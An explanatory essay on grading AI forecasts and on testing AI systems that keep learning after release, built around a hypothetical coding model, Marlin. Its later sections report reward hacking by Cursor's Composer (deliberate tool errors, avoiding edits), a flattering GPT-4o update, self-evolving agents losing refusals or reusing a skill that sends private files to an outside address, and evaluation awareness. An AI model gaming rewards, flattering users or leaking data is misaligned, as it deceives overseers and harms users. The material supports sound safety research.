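Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, an unsolved problem in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. That forecast is easy to grade, but one miss is weak evidence against the forecaster, because even a well-calibrated forecaster would be wrong on about four in ten forecasts made at 60%.

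A checkable forecast needs a date, a source that will settle the answer, a probability, and a record that nobody can change unnoticed. "Marlin will soon be good at hacking" has none of these. Marlin's team could instead forecast a 30% chance that the newest version will break into at least 12 of 40 unfamiliar practice servers in a test run by an outside security firm on 1 December.

The team should also decide how to score a forecast if the source for its answer disappears. In a 2025 survey by AI Digest, people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that nobody could score the answers because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework that April.

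Some forecasts have no agreed test of whether they came true. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Using the panel's agreement as the test gives the question a clear answer, but it makes the forecast partly about the panel's future opinions. It is easy to overlook that a question is about future opinions. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally misreported another question of this kind, and the institute corrected it after readers objected.

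*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) includes dated notes on changes to its model for predicting when AI will outperform human programmers. Readers can see that the model changed, but they have to trust that the notes are complete. A public registry is safer. A company that wants to keep a forecast secret can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file.

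### How panels did on AI progress

In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

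The forecast for 2026 was too low, but the score doesn't clearly show how much the models had improved. The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62% could get that score by chance. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, which made three different problems in total. By the reader's count, GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that AI had solved.

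The panel also forecast a METR measure of the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Length is the number of hours a human expert needs for the task. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

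Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling about every seven months. That spring, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. At those rates, 1.5 hours would grow to between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but within three weeks Mythos had already achieved most of the growth they forecast for the year.

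In an older tournament, held in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions have now resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Faster progress in language models than forecasters expected could explain all four misses, so they should count as fewer than four independent errors.

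The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply sceptical of technology. Across all the resolved questions, individuals did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend formula. A developer that consults experts should therefore ask several, take the median, and explain any large departure from the trend.

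AI Digest's survey drew a different crowd. Its 421 forecasters came mostly through the group's newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were closer on several benchmarks than on effects outside the laboratory:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
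| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

A median also hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Developers planning safeguards should prepare for these higher forecasts as well as the median, because it is usually better to have a safeguard ready a year early than a year late.

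### The authors' grading of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely, because they give people definite hypotheses to examine.

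In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with its scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of what the scenario predicted. For example, the project had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

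The overall figure depends on how the authors combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. The authors instead weighted each category equally, which produced 58% to 66%, because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of the pace of AI progress than other measures. That is a good reason, and the choice made their scenario look less accurate, so it probably wasn't self-serving. They could have removed the doubt by publishing the weighting rule with the scenario.

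The forecasters had also published a graph that contained an error. They reported that METR's task lengths were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph. An outside grader should use the graph, since forecasters could otherwise excuse any miss by saying they had meant something else.

Self-grading is riskier for predictions without numbers, most of which the authors judged to be on pace. They had predicted that models in real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". The authors acknowledge that this may be a counterexample, but point to a footnote excluding behaviour that users had encouraged, as they partly had with Grok. The defence is fair because the footnote was in the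 original, but a less sympathetic grader might have recorded a failure.

In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate to roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they had also removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Since SWE-bench Verified had been far behind the scenario, dropping it would raise the average even if progress hadn't sped up. Grading both the original list and the new one would separate the effect of faster progress from the effect of changing the list.

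The difference affects planning. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate programming in late 2027, before any allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff. At 75%, it would do so in mid-2027.

Outside graders have less reason to be generous than forecasters grading themselves. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for another set of AI predictions, marks claims as wrong, open or pending. It does not count the AI revenue prediction as a success, despite favourable headlines, because revenue was still behind the forecast.

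### METR's trial of experienced developers

Companies also rely on forecasts of how much AI speeds up programming, because a large speed-up could bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such forecasts in a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' work on their software projects and paid them $150 an hour.

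The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to one of the two conditions. When the developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, although the researchers paid them for accuracy. The 34 economists forecast a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts forecast 38%.

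The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. They misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking AI's work and sitting idle.

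Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers overestimated how useful AI would be, knew their projects very well, and worked on large, complex code. The tools were unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to newer tools, smaller projects or unfamiliar code. Because of chance variation, the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even so, the trial is strong evidence that developers' impressions of their own speed can be badly wrong.

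METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR was more worried that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join the trial, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

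Withholding tasks can hide some of the speed-up from AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. The average saving is 18.5%. If she withholds 20 of the tasks where AI helps most, the average for the remaining 80 falls to about 10.6%.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, and calls them only very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing tasks and developers and gets a 20% speed-up, but under assumptions its author chose to favour a high figure. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials that assign each developer to one condition for every task. The second design would stop developers from withholding tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take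 part.

Surveys may repeat the original mistake. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the trial. If METR repeats the survey in 2027 and gets 2.5, the forecast will have correctly predicted people's impressions, but testing whether those impressions are right would take another kind of measurement.

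### Forecasts of capability thresholds

AI Digest's forecasters estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk ratings for dangerous model capabilities during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

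All three happened. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show that the group lacked skill, but its error on weapons was in the more dangerous direction. Epoch AI attributes that error mainly to forecasters who underestimated how much a model could help people with only basic training.

These questions were about OpenAI's announcements, so forecasters had to predict both what models could do and what the company would admit. Some also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, but the best reported score was 20 points above the median forecast.

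The AI Digest forecasts came from outsiders. OpenAI has used data from real use to score its own forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, but those forecasts did not cover capability thresholds. Nobody could score OpenAI's warning that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, because "might" is compatible with either result. A developer could instead publish, for example, a 40% chance that its next model will reach a threshold by June, name the tests that will decide whether it has, and forecast what share of outside testers' attacks its safeguards will stop.

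The developer would also have to say what is likely to happen after the threshold is crossed. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters about AI that speeds up AI research. METR ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute partly because people disagree about what test results imply for the world, even when they can measure the capability.

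### How to revise a forecast

A good revision starts from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened or how fast they have usually changed. If Marlin's hacking score rose by 4 to 6 points in each of the last five versions, the team should expect it to rise by about 5 points in the next one, unless it can name a reason to expect otherwise.

The developer should then write down each reason for changing the forecast. When the AI Futures Project's forecasters shortened their estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months, they cited METR's revised set of tasks, results for new models, and further analysis of the existing data, all of which other people can check. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, also lowered the task length that he thinks AI must reach to automate programming from three years to one, because of how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. That reason is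 much harder to check.

Forecasters should be willing to revise their estimates in either direction. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a later revision after models did better than expected. Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 beat expectations but led to little revision, because some models are bound to be large improvements. Opus 4.6 then beat expectations again, which was harder to dismiss as chance.

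A forecaster can also check planned revisions for consistency. Suppose she gives a 25% chance of automation by 2029, and would raise it to 40% after a strong new model or lower it to 15% after a weak one. Her current forecast should equal the average of the two, weighted by how likely each model is:

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 15% = 25%

This works only if she gives the strong model a 40% chance. If she thinks the chance is higher, she should raise her forecast now. For the same reason, a forecaster who keeps revising in one direction is probably revising too slowly.

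After a miss, the forecaster needs to know whether the predicted trend or the measurement was wrong. *AI 2027* scored badly on how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of its authors says this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the size of the speed-up, not its rate of growth. In a hypothetical case, they first think AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast at the start of 2025 and predict 1.6 times by the end of the year. METR's trial then persuades them that the starting figure was 1.0, and they estimate 1.3 for the end of the year. The speed-up has grown by 0.3 as predicted, but comparing the new estimate with the original starting figure shows no growth.

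An error in the measure can also distort the trend. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 to 4 times within seven months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses the amount above 1, which grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. It says staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this hardly affects the growth rate unless the exaggeration has increased. That argument is weak when the starting value is so small. The developers METR studied also believed they were 1.25 times as fast, but they were slower. If the true speed-up at Anthropic rose from 1.05 to 2, the amount above 1 doubled more than four times, but if it rose from 1.2 to 2, that amount doubled just over twice.

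Linked questions help a team revise its forecast before any harm occurs. Marlin's team might give a 10% chance of a confirmed criminal attack with Marlin within six months if Marlin breaks into at least 12 practice servers, and 1% if it doesn't. If the team thinks Marlin has a 30% chance of reaching 12, the overall chance of an attack is 3.7%. If Marlin then breaks into 15, the team raises its forecast from 3.7% to 10% and can strengthen the safeguards that day.

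Such questions don't establish causes, a flaw that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses. Forecasters might expect more attacks if the company delays Marlin's release, because it would delay only after finding something alarming. The delay itself could still make attacks less likely.

AI could make it easy to ask hundreds of linked questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by so little that chance could easily explain it. However, Astral Codex Ten notes that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Marlin's company would also have particular reason to be cautious if it asked Marlin to forecast how dangerous Marlin will become.

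### Objections to relying on forecasts

Even a good forecasting record may not show whose predictions about catastrophes to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the people who were most accurate on short-term questions held no consistent view of long-term risks. Most of the tournament's questions are still open, and the next group resolves in 2030. By then, developers will have made many of the decisions the forecasts could have informed.

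Forecasts can also change what people do. If Marlin's company publishes a 5% chance that the next version reaches a dangerous threshold, its staff may interpret a borderline test result in the way that makes the forecast look good. Having an outsider judge the result would reduce that temptation. If the company forecasts 80% and cancels the version, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so its forecasters can set aside the chance of new laws or voluntary pauses. But OpenAI paused some training in 2026, so graders will have to decide whether the condition still holds.

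The easiest questions to settle may provide little evidence about harm. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's research problems give quick, clear feedback, whereas real AI research involves much larger and messier projects. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence of a similar gap in programming. AI agents could often write the core of a solution for the projects in their trial, but usually left out important documentation and tests.

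A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* makes the related criticism that its authors could grade benchmark scores precisely, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Developers can test parts of that claim sooner, for example by forecasting how often a model will try to leave its sandbox.

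## Testing a system that keeps learning

A forecast of how often a model will try to leave its sandbox applies to the model as it was at the time of the forecast. Suppose Marlin's team tests the new version in June, and Marlin then spends six months saving notes about customers' projects and learning from the edits they accept. By December, customers are using a different system from the one the team tested. The team can still learn from outcomes, but it also has to work out how Marlin has changed and how much of the old evidence still applies.

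### Four sources of change

The most familiar change is a new version, with different weights or standing instructions. Nearly all AI products change in this way.

Stored memory can change a system's behaviour while its weights stay the same. An agent may keep notes about a customer, rewrite its own operating instructions, or save a successful procedure as a "skill" to reuse. ChatGPT can already recall a user's name from an earlier chat, and the agent Hermes has a built-in process for writing its own skills.

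Some companies also update weights from live use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor gives one version to users, collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from their sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. Cursor releases the new version if it does not do significantly worse on the company's tests. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%.

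Other developers are taking a similar approach to Cursor's. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory sells customers, including Nvidia and the legal software company Harvey, a service that retrains open models on feedback from their own applications. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the documentation for the training framework RLinf, explains how to update a coding agent when users accept or reject its work.

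Cursor still tests each version before releasing it. No product appears yet to change its weights mid-session with no test before the next reply. No product appears to edit its own weights yet either, although researchers have begun to try this. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model whose best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

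Finally, users and attackers adapt to any product they use for long enough, even if the product stays the same. Thieves can learn which wording gets past Marlin's filter, and honest customers can come to trust Marlin with riskier work.

### The argument that evaluations expire

Testing a model before release is informative because users will get the same model that the evaluator tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that continual learning changes the model after release, so the evaluator's report eventually stops describing the system people are using.

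The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests but keeps learning, so its behavior can change without an attacker. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and because most of these users have legitimate reasons, it learns to give in. It may also develop evaluation awareness, recognizing when it is being tested and behaving more carefully.

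The essay distinguishes this danger from the risks of memory. A developer can delete a harmful document that a model retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The effects of safety training are also stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so new learning could overwrite them. After an accident, investigators would have to decide whether the original training, the later learning or both caused it.

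The essay shows that test results can expire and says that an evaluation has a "half-life," but it doesn't estimate how long that is, so developers have to measure it. A coding assistant might learn about new software for a year without becoming any more willing to write malware, in which case the original refusal tests would still be accurate.

The essay also says that continual learning at scale is "pretty far" off for frontier models. Cursor's work is evidence against this, since Composer already learns from live use on a large scale. Cursor used the same method earlier on Tab, its code-completion tool. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later model, Composer 2.5, outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at some of their lower reasoning settings. But Cursor's published results for live training are for Composer 1.5, so they don't show that this training made Composer 2.5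 competitive.

Composer is also a specialised model, and Cursor freezes it between updates, so the essay may still be right about a general-purpose frontier model that learns continuously. But frequent updates cause much the same difficulty for an outside evaluator. If an institute needs three weeks to test a model and the company releases a version every five hours, about 100 newer versions will be out when the institute finishes.

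### How much old evidence is worth

If a system changes gradually, a team can give each day's evidence less weight as it ages. Say that Marlin produces 100,000 turns a day without a serious failure, and the team lets past evidence keep 90% of its weight from one day to the next. The effective number of turns approaches a limit:

100,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 100,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000,000

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate can then never fall below about 3 in a million, however long the clean record lasts:

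| Days without a failure | Effective turns | Upper bound per million, with discounting | Upper bound per million, if Marlin never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 7 | 522,000 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 958,000 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 365 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 0.08 |

After a month, more clean days hardly improve the bound, because each day's new evidence only makes up for the relevance that older evidence loses as the system changes. A team that needs to rule out a rate of 1 in a million would need more traffic, a system that changes more slowly, or another kind of evidence.

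The result depends heavily on the assumption that evidence keeps 90% of its weight each day, which gives it a half-life of about six and a half days. The bound could fall to 0.3 per million if evidence kept 99% of its weight, but it could never fall below 15 per million if evidence kept only 50%. The team can't determine the right figure from a clean record. It could measure how quickly more common behaviour, such as false reports about tests, has changed, but it would have to assume that rare failures change no faster.

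Discounting also assumes that Marlin changes gradually. If last night's update raised the failure rate to 20 per million turns, the team's bound would still be 3 per million this morning. The first 100,000 turns after the update would also have about a 14% chance of containing no failures, which would seem to confirm the bound. After any change that might be large, the team should therefore count only evidence collected since then.

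This would leave little data on each version of a product that changes as often as Composer. If Marlin received new weights every five hours, each version would produce only about 21,000 turns, and a clean record would give an upper bound of 144 per million turns. To claim a lower rate, the team would have to assume that each version behaves much like the one before it. That assumption belongs in the log, along with an observation that would contradict it.

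### Predictions that change outcomes

A system can also change the data it learns from through performative effects, as when a sepsis warning leads to treatment that prevents the sepsis. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a prediction that helps to make itself come true. A bank estimates that a customer is likely to default, so it charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

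Suppose Marlin estimates how many minutes a repair will take, and programmers tend to use the time they expect to need. If Marlin shows an estimate of θ minutes, the average repair takes:

y = 10 + 0.5θ

Marlin starts with an estimate of 0, and the repairs take 10 minutes. The team retrains it on those repairs, so it estimates 10, but they now take 15. Each round of retraining corrects the last error and causes a smaller one:

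| Estimate shown | Average time taken |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 15 | 17.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 |
| 20 | 20 |

The estimates approach 20, where they finally match the times they produce. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the outcomes it causes would give the same model again. In their notation, D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes when people use model θ, and the loss ℓ measures the error. Retraining then chooses the next model as follows:

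θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over outcomes z from D(θₜ)

"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining settles on a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. ε limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For the squared error in Marlin's example, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the estimates converge. If each extra minute in the estimate added 1.5 minutes to the repair, the estimates would go from 0 to 10, 25 and 47.5, and keep growing.

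Retraining can also make a system's predictions switch back and forth without ever settling. For example, an app might predict a traffic jam, so every driver avoids the road and it stays clear. If the company retrains the app on that day's traffic, the app predicts a clear road, and everyone returns and causes a jam. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar mathematical example in which no stable model exists.

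A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Marlin's estimate of 20 minutes is accurate, but the repairs take twice as long as they did at the start. A team that checked only the accuracy of the estimates would think the model was working well. A stable model can also have a larger error than another model would. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the best possible one must be close when predictions affect outcomes only weakly. This guarantee weakens as the effects get stronger, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where retraining converges on the model with the largest error.

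*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to algorithms that update with each new piece of data, and proves that a broad class of them also converges to stability. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys ways to reach stability faster, such as combining the results of several earlier rounds of training. Some of the surveyed methods may favour models whose data vary little, which can increase bias.

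People who deliberately adapt to a model are harder to deal with. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who change whatever the bank's model rewards, such as their number of open credit lines, without becoming more likely to repay. They change a feature more when the model gives it more weight. Deploying the model therefore makes the feature less informative than it was in the original data.

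The theory also assumes that a given model leads to the same outcomes whenever the company uses it. Attackers who learn can violate this assumption. If thieves have found a way around Marlin's old filter, they will still know it when the company switches that filter back on. If the company relied on old data from that filter, it would then underestimate how many attacks get through.

### Experiments on agents that modify themselves

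Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents that improve themselves also become less safe. In one experiment, a coding agent repaired ordinary software for three rounds and saved a summary of strategies that worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs, with and without the summary. In another, an automated search spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps by which it solves a problem. The researchers made the same kind of harmful requests before and after the search:

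| What the agent improved | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful programs before | Harmful programs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The final workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts at each request and chose the best, which tended to be the most detailed program. That works well for ordinary code, but the most detailed answer to a harmful request may also be the most dangerous.

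The memory experiment doesn't show whether the agent's strategies caused the decline or whether any long text in the prompt would have had some of the same effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) supports the first explanation. It found that harmless experience can make an agent act unsafely because the experience consists mainly of actions to carry out. For example, instructions for lighting something may be harmless in one household task and dangerous in another.

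Shao and colleagues also found that safety can decline at very different speeds. In models that trained themselves on problems they had generated, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. In a simulation of customer service, an agent with a memory stayed safe for 50 rounds but was much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, so it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check, so it shows that a sudden collapse is possible but not how common it is.

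Their results for tools are harder to interpret. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it in the second. Across eight models, the second task had an unsafe result 65.5% of the time. But the researchers didn't compare these agents with agents that started from scratch each time, which might have written equally insecure code. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) later repeated the tests of memory and tools.

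*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent's saved skills can carry harm from one task to another. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up an automatic step that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup of a new project, and the agent sends that project's files to the same address.

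Each of Mao and colleagues' 25 tests had 21 tasks. In the first 18, blocks of three malicious tasks alternated with blocks of three harmless ones, and the agent updated its skills after each block. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session that kept only the skills. Mao and colleagues tried 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All of them saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Since half of the first 18 tasks were malicious, these results apply to an agent under sustained attack rather than to ordinary use.

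*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) avoided malicious requests. It gave agents the emails, calendar, finances and health records of an imaginary person, and compared each learning agent with a frozen copy on the same tasks. Learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their frozen copies failed none. The frozen copies' zero is misleading because the researchers revised each test up to five times in search of a version that only the learning agent would fail.

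The count of every version tried is more informative than the headline result. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the frozen copies failed 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the learning agent failed, and in 242 only the frozen copy did. Overall, learning made the agents less safe, but by much less than the headline result suggests. Both rates come from a search for failures, so neither is an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

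Learning also made the agents more useful, so a developer who compared only the number of completed tasks would often choose the more dangerous system. In the 720 selected tests, learning agents completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the frozen copies. Mao and colleagues found that learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of their 21 combinations, but increased harm on malicious tasks in 17.

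### Ratings and tests as training signals

When a system changes to score better on a measurement, that measurement becomes a training signal. Training partly on users' ratings helped make an updated version of GPT-4o flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the update. A system that learns continually can repeat this kind of mistake every few hours.

Suppose 98 of every 100 customers who object to one of Marlin's refusals are honest security staff, and the other two are thieves. All 100 give a better rating if Marlin gives in. If Marlin learned from the ratings alone, it would learn to give in every time. Helping the thieves would count as a success, since the people whose passwords they steal don't rate the session.

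Jackson and colleagues report two ways that Composer exploited its rewards. In one case, Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such mistakes deliberately on tasks that it would probably fail. Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, which is worse than the 0 points from a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting attempts with incorrect tool use as failures.

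Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it didn't write. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, so no single session would have revealed the problem. Cursor noticed it by monitoring the share of responses that contained edits, and then changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulations, because real users notice when their work isn't done. This is a good argument for faults that users can see, but a much weaker one for a hidden security flaw. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, whereas a thief might not exploit the flaw for months.

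Safety tests can become training signals in the same way. If test conversations go through the same system as customers' conversations, the model may learn how to pass the tests. Even if the model never learns from a test, the tests can still act as a training signal if the company keeps submitting new versions until one passes. A company that makes a version every five hours makes about 34 a week. If all of them are unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is an 83% chance that at least one passes.

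Das and colleagues guarded against this by letting their agents see whether they had completed a task, but never their safety scores. A developer can do the same by excluding test conversations from training and keeping some tests for occasional use. But once the developer changes the training to improve a result on those tests, they become part of the training, even if the model never sees the questions.

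### Snapshots, frozen copies and limits on change

Developers can store a snapshot of the system at every update, including its weights, memory, tools and instructions. If Marlin starts deleting files on Friday, the team can restore Thursday's version and investigate. To find which update introduced the fault, the team can test the middle one of the past week's 34 snapshots, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. This takes at most six tests. The search works only if the fault persists once it appears and is common enough for a test to reveal it.

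Restoring a snapshot also discards anything useful Marlin has learned since it was taken. Snapshots of memory may contain customers' private information, so keeping them for a long time creates a privacy risk.

A frozen copy of the system helps identify the source of a change. Suppose Marlin's rate of false reports rises from 20 to 60 per 100,000 turns between January and June. When the team runs the June requests through a frozen copy of the January version, the copy's rate is 50. Changes in the requests therefore explain about 30 of the 40 additional false reports per 100,000 turns, and Marlin's learning explains about 10.

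The comparison is imperfect because the frozen copy receives conversations that the learning version has shaped, and because the team can't let both versions carry out the same commands on a customer's server. The copy also has no information about software released after January, so it becomes a less useful standard over time. A frozen copy can also be unsafe. The one in the SEABench experiment had 833 failures.

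Another remedy is to limit how far a system may drift from the version evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls these limits drift bounds and says nobody has fully developed them. The main difficulty is choosing what to measure. A limit on how much the weights change could easily fail, because a small edit can have a large effect. The Rio Times describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

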